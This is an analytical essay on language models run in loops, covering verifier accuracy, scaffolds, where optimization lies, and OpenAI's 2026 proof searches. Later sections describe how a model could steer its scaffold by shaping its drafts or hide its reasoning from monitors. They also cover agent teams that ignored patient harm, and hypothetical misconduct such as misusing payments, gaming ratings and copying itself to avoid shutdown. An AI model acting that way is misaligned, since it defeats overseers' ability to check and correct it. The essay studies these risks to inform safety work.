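The second factor is the chance that at least one draft passes, which approaches 1 as the number of drafts, *N*, grows. The precision doesn't depend on *N*, so it limits how often the loop can return a right answer. Suppose a predictor gets a hard question right 1% of the time, and the verifier always accepts a right answer.

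| Tries | Success with a perfect verifier | Success if the verifier also passes 5% of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 500 | 99% | 17% |

In 500 tries, the imperfect verifier accepts about 5 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and it can't tell them apart. For the first few tries it does nearly as well as a perfect verifier, so the problem is easy to miss in a small test.

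A second check can help a great deal. If it also passes 5% of wrong answers, but its mistakes are independent of the first check's, only 0.25% of wrong answers get past both, and 80% of accepted answers are right. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it doesn't help.

The rarer the right answers are, the better the verifier has to be. For half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier can accept wrong answers only about as often as the predictor produces right ones. If one plan in a million is brilliant and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad plan in a thousand, 99.9% of the accepted plans will be bad.

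### Errors in a chain of steps

Agents also need checks because long tasks give them many chances to fail. If each of 100 steps works 99% of the time and any failure ruins the task, the agent finishes

0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time

If a checker catches and repairs nine in ten errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent finishes a 100-step task 0.999^100 ≈ 90% of the time. The task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

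False alarms can cancel this benefit. Suppose the checker also flags 5% of the correct steps, and one in five of the resulting repairs breaks something that worked. Each step then fails about 1.1% of the time, and the agent finishes 33% of its tasks, fewer than it would without a checker.

The calculation treats every uncorrected error as fatal, which is too strict for much real work. When a script crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again. Errors that produce no message, such as a wrong number copied into a spreadsheet, fit the calculation better.

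### Repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest loop, which gives a model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the attempts separate. One benchmark they used was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, where a repair counts if it passes the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, repaired 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one repair passed for 56% of the bugs. The best system at the time repaired 43% with a single attempt.

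The weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from the loop. Running a weaker model several times could also be cheaper than running a better one once. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for about $11, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

These results depend on a very good verifier, because the same tests were used to select a successful repair and to define success. A programmer facing a new bug rarely has such tests in advance. Even the benchmark's tests could give different results for the same repair on 11.3% of the bugs.

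When Brown and colleagues tried mathematics problems without an automatic check, running the loop for longer barely helped. They drew up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. At least one of the first 100 answers was right for 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of 10,000 was right for 98.4%. To pick an answer, they tried taking the most common one, and they tried using a reward model, which is a model that scores answers. The best of these methods picked a right answer for 40.5% of the problems when given 100 answers and 41.4% when given 10,000. Majority voting fails when the right answer appears only ten times in 10,000 and a wrong answer appears more often.

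For a loop to help, the predictor must also already have some ability at the task. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia, a family of small base models, solved none, probably because its training text contained little code.

Average success rates don't show how much difficulty varies between problems. Iyengar, reanalysing the same data, noted that the Llama model answered the mathematics problems correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but ten tries solved only 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than one might expect, since it tended to fail on the same problems.

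### Models that check their own reasoning

In 2023, models mostly could not check their own answers well enough to make outside tests unnecessary. That year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported that models did not get better at reasoning problems when asked to review and revise their answers without any hint about whether those answers were right. Outside feedback did help. Models wrote better programs when they could see the results of running their code, and they corrected themselves more successfully with a search engine or a calculator. The paper also pointed out that revision uses several model calls, so a fair test should compare it with other ways of using several calls, such as majority voting.

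Another 2023 paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, reported that models could often repair a faulty step once somebody pointed it out, but had trouble finding it themselves. As the calculation about false alarms suggests, a model that can't tell good steps from bad ones may do as much harm as good by revising them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued from such results that language models can produce plausible plans from what they have read, but can't guarantee that a plan works or reliably judge one. In the planning problems that AI researchers have long studied, such as stacking blocks in a given order, an ordinary program can check exactly whether each action is possible when its turn comes. He therefore proposed relying on outside checkers for any guarantee, in a loop where the model suggests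 a plan, the checkers list its faults, and the model tries again with the list in its prompt.

Kambhampati is sceptical about models, but his argument supports premise 4. His loop can solve problems that the model can't solve reliably alone, if somebody can write the checkers. People can write them for stacking blocks and train timetables, but nobody knows how to write an exact checker for a marketing campaign.

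A model that can judge its own answers could improve itself if developers trained it on the answers it accepted. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) measured how much better a model's answers became when they were filtered by its own verdicts. On grade-school mathematics, the gain varied erratically with the model and with how the researchers asked for the verdict. In the Qwen-1.5 family, a multiple-choice verdict gave a relative gain of 7.5% for the version with 7 billion weights and a loss of 6.1% for the version with 14 billion. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a score, every version from 1.8 billion weights upwards gained, but never by more than 2.5%.

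This history no longer describes the best models. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers now rewards a model for noticing a mistake before it finishes. The proofs that OpenAI's models wrote in 2026 suggest that this works, at least in mathematics. A model that got each step right 99% of the time and caught no mistakes would write a correct 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts. A model that regularly writes long, correct proofs must therefore make far fewer mistakes or catch most of them.

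### Verifiers that make mistakes

Most verifiers are less reliable than a proof checker but better than guessing. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Stroebl and colleagues, examined loops that rely on ordinary software tests. With a perfect verifier, a loop could keep trying until it succeeded. But tests pass some faulty programs, so repeated attempts can raise accuracy only up to a limit, and the best number of attempts is often small.

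They also found that more accurate models tended to have more of their wrong programs accepted. Iyengar repeated the analysis with 17 models on short programming exercises. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler.

This doesn't make a strong model worse overall. If the model gets an exercise right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, then 97% of the accepted programs are right. If it gets an exercise right only 5% of the time, 14% of the accepted programs are right. The tests are therefore least reliable on the problems where a loop is supposed to help most. When a verifier gives scores, developers can partly fix this by raising the pass mark for the stronger model. In Iyengar's comparison of 19 reward models, the effect disappeared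 once each model's correct answers passed at the same rate.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers to 500 mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced false acceptances by a quarter, and a loop choosing among 64 drafts submitted the right answer 4.8 percentage points more often.

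Weaver, a 2025 method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines many weak verifiers into one score. In Iyengar's tests, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave the right result for 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions, it gave the right result for about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge. The answers came from a 2024 model, so the percentages will have changed since, but developers should still test a verifier on problems with known answers before they rely on it, and test it again when they change the model.

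### Loops that improve programs

A loop can also build on its best earlier attempts instead of starting each draft from nothing. In Google DeepMind's 2025 system AlphaEvolve, language models suggest changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each new version. The system stores promising versions and puts some of them in later prompts so the models can improve on them. The models' weights don't change during the search. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a famous method from 1969 needs 49. A computer can check such a method exactly, so thousands of bad suggestions waste only computing time.

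Similar loops are much less dependable elsewhere. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automatic improvement, even though free software for it is plentiful. The researchers attribute the low figure to choices an engineer has to make before the loop starts, and they tested three of these choices.

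One factor is the program that the loop starts from. Nie and colleagues had a model improve programs for two prediction contests, starting from either a single function or several separate ones. In one contest, the best result from several functions beat 86.6% of human entries, compared with 72.7% for the single function. In the other, the single function did better, beating 75.6% of human entries compared with 54.6% for several functions.

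Another factor is how much of each trial the model is shown before it makes a change. In a test on eight Atari games, the loop did better in four when the model was shown a longer stretch of play and better in the other four when it revised the program after every action. The third factor is how many examples the model is shown at once. A prompt for recommending films reached 89% accuracy when the loop used one example at a time and 68% when it used three, but three worked better for several other tasks.

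Nie and colleagues then combined the three choices. One model rewrote an agent's scaffold, and a smaller model used the scaffold to do command-line tasks. Depending on the settings, the finished agent completed between 33% and 80% of one set of tasks. The settings that gave 80% gave only 27% on a second, harder set, where other settings reached 40%. Each score is based on 15 tasks, so one task changes it by nearly 7 points, and some of the variation must be chance. But an engineer who tuned the loop only on the first set would not have chosen the best settings for the second.

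One rule for dividing the model's attention between more examples and longer ones was tuned on command-line tasks and then applied to software engineering, where it came within one percentage point of the best setting tried at every budget. It was less reliable when tuned on software engineering and applied to command-line tasks. At one budget it gave 44%, while another setting gave 63%. People still have to set up most such loops by trial and error, in effect running a slower loop around the automatic one.

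### OpenAI's mathematics runs

The largest published search of this kind took place in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model proved that a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof settled a famous question about the equations that govern moving fluids.

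OpenAI started on 1 September with groups of agents working on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth and others that it breaks down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents over from other problems and showed them the new result.

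The staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. During the search, they switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

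A weaker model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to confirm the proof by translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Thousands of copies of a stronger model had taken nearly four days to find the proof, so this shows the generator-verifier gap on a large scale. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still had to make sure that the statement in Lean was the one they wanted to prove.

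It is hard to say how much of this success came from the loop. The model was new and improved during the run, people redirected the search, and OpenAI's account includes no attempt by a single agent for comparison. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had published. They had built flows with infinite speed by stacking infinitely many well-behaved layers, but the outside force they used was not smooth, so the agents began with a promising approach and a known missing step.

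Four weeks later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which it puts very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens.

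| | Navier–Stokes, September | Manuscripts, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | about 10,000 at once | mostly one per problem |
| Tokens | about 130 billion | very roughly 1 to 20 million per result |
| Human guidance | repeated new prompts and changes of direction | mostly a single prompt |
| Cost | several million dollars | very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |
| Complete Lean proof | yes | for 42% of the results |

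The September search used about 13 million tokens per agent on average, which is within the range for one October result. It was therefore something like 10,000 October attempts at the same problem, except that the agents could share what they found.

The October results show that a strong model can solve many open problems without a large outer loop. Only a few months earlier, OpenAI had needed more elaborate methods. For a July proof, described in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, it used a prompt that had the model divide its work among as many as 64 agents, partly because agents that compare their work produce fewer false proofs. Most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort. But an October attempt still contained a loop, since the agent reasoned for hours over its own earlier text. Much of the search that engineers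 used to write into a scaffold now seems to happen in that reasoning.

About 9% of the 4,000 problems led to a published result, and it's unclear how many of the rest could be solved with more attempts. Iyengar's analysis suggests caution about expecting many, because problems left unsolved after a first attempt are harder than average.

Checking was also less complete than in September. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of releasing them. Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. One prompt can now produce a manuscript that takes an expert days to read, so checking a proof that has no Lean version may take more work than finding it.

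### Cheap checks and slow ones

Loops have improved predictors most where checks are quick, accurate and harmless to repeat. Proof checkers meet all three conditions, and software tests meet them fairly well. Running 500 checks in a row takes about eight minutes if each takes a second, but about 42 years if each takes a month, as some biological experiments do. A laboratory with enough money can run experiments side by side, but a company can't try 500 plans for the same year and keep the best one.

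A loop with an open-ended goal, such as making a company successful, can replace slow checks with a predictor's forecasts of which plans would work, as WebDreamer does with web pages. But forecasts can be wrong, and these errors limit how well the loop can perform. Drafting more plans brings the loop closer to that limit but doesn't raise it.

An open-ended project contains many steps that a program can check, such as whether a website loads, a password works or a payment has arrived. A loop will become very reliable at these steps, but the overall result may still depend on steps that a program can't check. Suppose a project has 95 checkable steps, each of which succeeds 99.9% of the time, and five judgements that nobody can check, each of which is right 80% of the time. The whole project succeeds 30% of the time. Making the checkable steps perfect would raise this only to 33%. Making each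 judgement right 95% of the time would instead raise it to 70%, but that takes a better predictor rather than a longer loop.

This calculation is too pessimistic about projects that allow recovery. A company that hires the wrong supplier can usually find another, and an agent that notices the mistake early loses little. The agent's ability then depends on how soon and how clearly its mistakes show up. Sales figures arrive every day, while damage to a reputation may take years to appear. A loop will tend to get better at whatever its operators measure often, and it may do this by finding harmful ways to raise the score.

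The plans that worry Yudkowsky most, such as one for taking control of the world, are hard to improve by repeated trials. A failed attempt would alert people and could not be undone, and there are no past successes to test a forecast against. A system could still practise many of the parts, including breaking into computers and persuading people, because those give quick results. But it would have to rely on the quality of its predictions for the plan as a whole, since a longer search with a poor verifier would mostly find plans that only seem workable.

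## Where the optimizer is: weights, scaffold or whole system

When a predictor run in a loop reaches a result that it would have missed on its own, people disagree about which part did the optimizing. The answer matters most when the result is harmful, because the developers have to decide whether to retrain the model, rewrite the scaffold, or keep both and change how they interact. People disagree partly because they use different tests for what counts as an optimizer.

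### In the weights

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest test. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The test depends on the algorithm the system runs, so behaviour alone can't show whether the system passes. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a shape that would do this.

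Training is an optimizer by this test, since it searches through possible weights for ones that predict well. Hubinger and colleagues thought training might sometimes produce a network that runs a search of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it.

A mesa-optimizer acquires its objective through training, and that objective may differ from the one its developers intended. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things. Nobody can tell which until it enters a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

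Christiano argues that good prediction rewards goal-directed thinking, which is a reason to expect something similar in language models. A discussion of Anthropic's research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, gives a very small example. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To predict "An" instead of "A", a model has to work out that the following word begins with a vowel. So training rewards some thought about later words even when it scores only the next one.

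### In the scaffold

Karnofsky's program has everything the 2019 definition requires, but those parts are outside the predictor. The scaffold contains the list of actions, the scoring function and the rule that keeps the best action, while the predictor only supplies forecasts. A different predictor that made the same forecasts would lead the program to choose the same plan. Because the weights stay frozen, the scaffold also contains whatever lasts from one call to the next, such as notes on earlier steps. Veedrac describes this kind of system as evolving "around the model".

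The division is less clear with language models. WebDreamer's scaffold picks the action with the highest rating, but GPT-4o both proposes and rates the actions. GPT-4o also has to interpret WebDreamer's instructions, which are in English. A rule that gives one point per hour on the beach and subtracts one for every £20 spent means the same thing whichever model is running, but a model told to book "a pleasant weekend by the sea" has to decide what is pleasant. The scaffold then contains the wording of the objective, while the weights determine most of what it means.

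Locating the optimizer in the scaffold works worst for the plain act-and-observe loop, which has no score and no rule for choosing.

### In the whole system

Some devices steer towards an outcome that no part of them stores. A toilet's float valve refills the cistern to the same level after every flush. The length of the float's arm and the position of the valve together determine that level.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski raised this kind of case against the 2019 definition. The definition excludes bottle caps, as it should, but it also excludes plants and complicated thermostat-like systems. Demski thought such a system could still be severely misaligned, though not by secretly planning to turn on people.

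Flint instead judges a system from outside, by which outcomes it keeps reaching when circumstances change, regardless of which part of it makes the corrections.

Judging from outside can attribute objectives to things that pursue none. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to pursue its "behavioural objective", and they point out that even a brick has one, which is to behave exactly like that brick. Disturbing the system rules out such empty cases, but only if the tester picks informative disturbances. The agent's real objective would stay unknown however many mazes with red doors the tester used. Judging from inside is uncertain too, because Hubinger and colleagues said they didn't know whether internal search was necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

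### A swap test

Engineers can investigate where the optimizer is in a particular system by changing one part at a time. They can run the same model in different scaffolds, then different models in the same scaffold, and finally edit the objective in just one place.

Suppose two models can plan the seaside weekend. The general model proposes the bus in 30% of its drafts and the train in the rest. A railway company has trained the other model to sell train tickets, and this one proposes the bus in only 2%. There are also two scaffolds. The plain scaffold books whatever the model writes first. The searching scaffold collects ten drafts and books the cheapest, which is the bus if any draft includes it. If the drafts are independent, the bookings come out as follows:

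| Share of weekends booked by bus | Plain scaffold | Searching scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General model | 30% | 97% |
| Railway's model | 2% | 18% |

How much the scaffold matters depends on the model, and vice versa. Changing the scaffold makes a difference of 67 percentage points with the general model but only 16 with the railway's model. Changing the model makes a difference of 28 points in the plain scaffold and 79 in the searching one.

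Statisticians have a standard way to average over such a table. Here it attributes a little over half of the variation to the model, a third to the scaffold and an eighth to the particular pairing. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, also reports a measure that credits the pairing to the scaffold:

scaffold's share = (variation due to scaffold + variation due to pairing) / total variation

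By that measure, the scaffold's share in the weekend example rises from a third to about 45%, although not one booking has changed.

These shares measure influence on the result, but locating the goal requires the last part of the test. Suppose an engineer changes the searching scaffold's rule from "cheapest" to "most comfortable", which favours the train. With the general model, bus bookings fall from 97% to almost none, so the scaffold's rule was setting the goal. With the railway's model, the system took the train 82% of the time even when the rule favoured the bus, so most of its goal was in the weights.

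With 200 drafts instead of ten, and the rule set to "cheapest", the system would choose the bus 98% of the time even with the railway's model. With the same weights and the same rule, either the model or the scaffold can control the result, depending on how many drafts the scaffold collects.

The test should also include setbacks, such as a cancelled train, because the part of the system that sets the goal may not be the part that responds when something goes wrong.

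### Planning inside the model

Since 2025, researchers have been able to look for planning directly in the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A pattern for "rabbit" was active inside the network before the second line began, which suggests that the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers altered the pattern, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the model had two possible endings ready, "rabbit" and "habit".

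Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this result into a definition of planning with two conditions. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and also to write earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to read the later word from the network's internal state isn't enough. For example, anyone can tell what a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 will write three numbers later, even though counting in twos takes no plan.

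Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Patterns for words like "accountant" were active before the models produced the article, and switching them off made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model got the article wrong, making these patterns five times stronger often corrected it.

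The same models planned much less in poetry. The larger ones completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme and often settled on the rhyming word early, but seldom shaped the rest of the line around it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar gap between having information and using it. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in large models from three families. Replacing that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B. It did almost nothing in every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion weights, because those models kept referring back to the last word of the first line.

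Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models, some with only about a billion weights.

These results are evidence against the idea that a predictor picks each word without accounting for what comes later. But they are far from showing that the predictor is a mesa-optimizer, because the plans concern text, usually a few words of it, and none of the studies found a model comparing many options against an objective.

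### Reasoning that nobody can read

Other evidence suggests that larger amounts of thinking are moving inside the network. The usual measure of a base model's predictions is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(each correct token))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one fifth lowers the perplexity to 5, which is better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that lower perplexity in the base model improves the reasoning a model does without writing it down. Some changes to the network's architecture also improve it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer draganover collected further evidence that the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning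 persists after later training.

Part of Christiano's prediction looks right, since better predictors do more reasoning internally. This doesn't show that the reasoning is goal-directed, because multiplying two numbers without writing out the steps is also internal reasoning.

draganover also mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The number of passes could serve as the dial that Yudkowsky found missing in GPT-3, and it would be inside the network, where no scaffold controls it.

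The case for locating the optimizer in the scaffold is weaker when the model compares plans internally, because a scaffold can score and reject only what the model writes. If a model considers ten plans but writes down only one, the scaffold can't compare it with the other nine.

Some people worry that a capable model could work out what kind of loop it is in. The loop is usually simple, perhaps a few lines of code that collect drafts, score them and repeat. A model that understood this could write its drafts so that the scaffold selects the plan the model already favours. In the weekend example, it could propose ten train journeys or overstate the bus fare. The scaffold would still search and report a winner, but the real planning would have happened in the weights.

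Defenders of looped systems answered, when GPT-4 was the leading model, that this would be very hard to do. The model would have to

1. realise from an isolated prompt that its answer will drive an agent's actions,
2. form a plan for steering that agent, and
3. store the plan where it can find it again after its memory is wiped, without anyone noticing.

Critics thought a model could easily recognise that it was in a loop. A prompt might list several ideas that had already failed and why they failed, and these might be exactly the ideas the model would have tried first. The model could infer that earlier copies of itself had worked on the problem. It also wouldn't have to store a plan if it would arrive at the same one each time it read a similar prompt.

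The critics' position has become stronger since then. Prompts for today's agents commonly describe the tools and state that the model can act, and developers train models inside such scaffolds, so a model hardly has to infer anything. It is also less clear that the scaffold does much of the planning, since most of OpenAI's October 2026 proofs came from a single prompt to one agent. The second step still requires the model to have a purpose that differs from the scaffold's, and a model can know about the loop without having such a purpose.

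The swap test can help detect this kind of steering. If the general model's ten drafts were independent, the searching scaffold would find the bus 97% of the time. A much lower figure would mean something links the drafts. The cause may be harmless, because models often repeat themselves, but the engineers would know to look for it in how the drafts are related.

### How much of an agent's success comes from each part

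Engineers have already tested many combinations of models and scaffolds, mostly on software tasks. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses coding results for ten models and ten scaffolds, with each model run in at least two scaffolds. The model accounts for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. The sample is small, so the scaffold's share could plausibly range from 2% to 39%. Some pairings mattered a great deal. A scaffold from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

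The scaffold mattered even less in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. Both figures are low because success depended so much on the task. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

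In other comparisons, the scaffold matters much more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software work, and 34% in a generalist scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% after the same change. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points, or 4 of 15 customer-service tasks, though chance alone could move a score by about half as much.

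These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the result depends on which scaffolds a study compares. Three well-made coding scaffolds will produce similar scores, while a scaffold meant for something else can make a good model perform badly. Stronger models may also need less help from the scaffold. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software repair depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The two ranges come from different sets of scaffolds, so the comparison is rough.

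Every agent in these studies had a scaffold, so the scaffold's small share doesn't mean that the model could work without one. The studies also gave every combination of model and scaffold the same goal and measured how often it succeeded. They are good evidence about where an agent's skill comes from, but they don't show where its goals come from.

### The same model, alone and in a team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing goals. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running the same model, then checked which of two conflicting goals the finished work favoured.

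One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and the instructions said that a missed case would be fatal.

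Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs written by the model alone. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

In these teams, a manager agent gave each of the eight other agents one piece of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Team members might ignore the harm, explain it away or treat fixing it as somebody else's job. Psychologists who study human bystanders call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of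 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document alone didn't make teams test more often. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made each agent more cautious about its own piece.

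The models ranked differently on a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Missed checks explained less of the difference on this job, and explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently in teams.

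This is strong evidence for looking at the whole system. The single agent and the team had the same weights and stated goals, yet the balance between saving money and saving patients changed. No agent had to prefer the cheaper program. As with the water level in the cistern, the result depended on how the parts fitted together: each agent kept to its assigned piece, which is usually a good habit, but none was assigned the whole task.

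Christian List, who helped develop the philosophical concept of group agency, holds that collectives such as companies and nation-states are best understood as goal-directed agents. Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* with him (2026) applies this idea to swarms of AI agents.

A group of agents doesn't necessarily work well together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated people who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group meal. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Meal ordering improved when the scaffold blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, so a scaffold change helped with a problem that no single agent had.

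### Where to inspect and where to intervene

| Where the optimizer is | What to inspect | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The network's internal state, and its behaviour in unusual situations | Training |
| Scaffold | Code, prompts and stored notes | The score, the number of drafts, the available tools |
| Whole system | The assembled system, during setbacks and with its real division of work | Who checks what, and who has authority to fix it |

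Looking for the optimizer in the wrong place can lead people to miss a problem or apply the wrong fix. Bengio and colleagues want auditors to read a system's goals in its scaffold, which would work for the general model in the searching scaffold. If the scaffold used the railway's model instead, the auditor would read "choose the cheapest" and miss the model's preference for trains. Retraining that model would help, but retraining wouldn't fix a scoring rule that rewards theft. A company that tested Mythos Preview only as a single agent would have had no warning of how its sepsis teams would behave.

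There is no single answer to where the optimizer is in looped predictors, because the question combines at least three others: what sets the goal, what finds a way to reach it, and what detects when something has gone wrong. In a long search with a numerical score and a base model, the scaffold sets the goal and does much of the search. In a plain act-and-observe loop around a heavily trained model, most of this happens in the weights. Engineers can investigate each question for a particular system by swapping components, although the answers may change with the next model. Reinforcement learning and better pretraining are moving more of the search into the weights.

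Restricting the available actions helps wherever the optimizer is. If the weekend planner has no way to make payments, it can't itself pay with a stranger's bank card, whether the plan to do so came from the weights, the scoring rule or confusion among nine agents.

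## Whether looped predictors pursue ends nobody gave them

A planner can't steal a train fare if it can't make payments, but developers would have less need for such limits if looped predictors only ever did what people asked. According to Premise 6, these predictors will do more than that, because capable optimizers can be expected to seek things nobody asked them to seek, such as access and money.

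Four kinds of misconduct are easy to confuse. If the weekend planner pays with a stranger's bank card only to get the traveller to the beach, it has used a bad means to an end that somebody gave it. If it is told to earn a high customer rating and fills in the survey itself, it is pursuing the rating instead of the satisfaction the rating was meant to measure. If it copies itself to another computer so that nobody can switch it off before Saturday, it has an instrumental subgoal. If it keeps collecting card details after the user has moved on to a different task, the subgoal has become an end in itself. Most experiments test for bad means and for gaming the measure, while the most serious warnings are about subgoals that outlast the task.

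### Soares's claim about long tasks

In 2023, Nate Soares argued that language models' apparent lack of desires and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. He was replying to the many people who thought the lack of desires had discredited the old warnings about agents. He used "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

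Soares argued that a long task in the real world brings surprises that no plan can foresee. A system that drifted from its target after each surprise would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. He thought this was close to a tautology.

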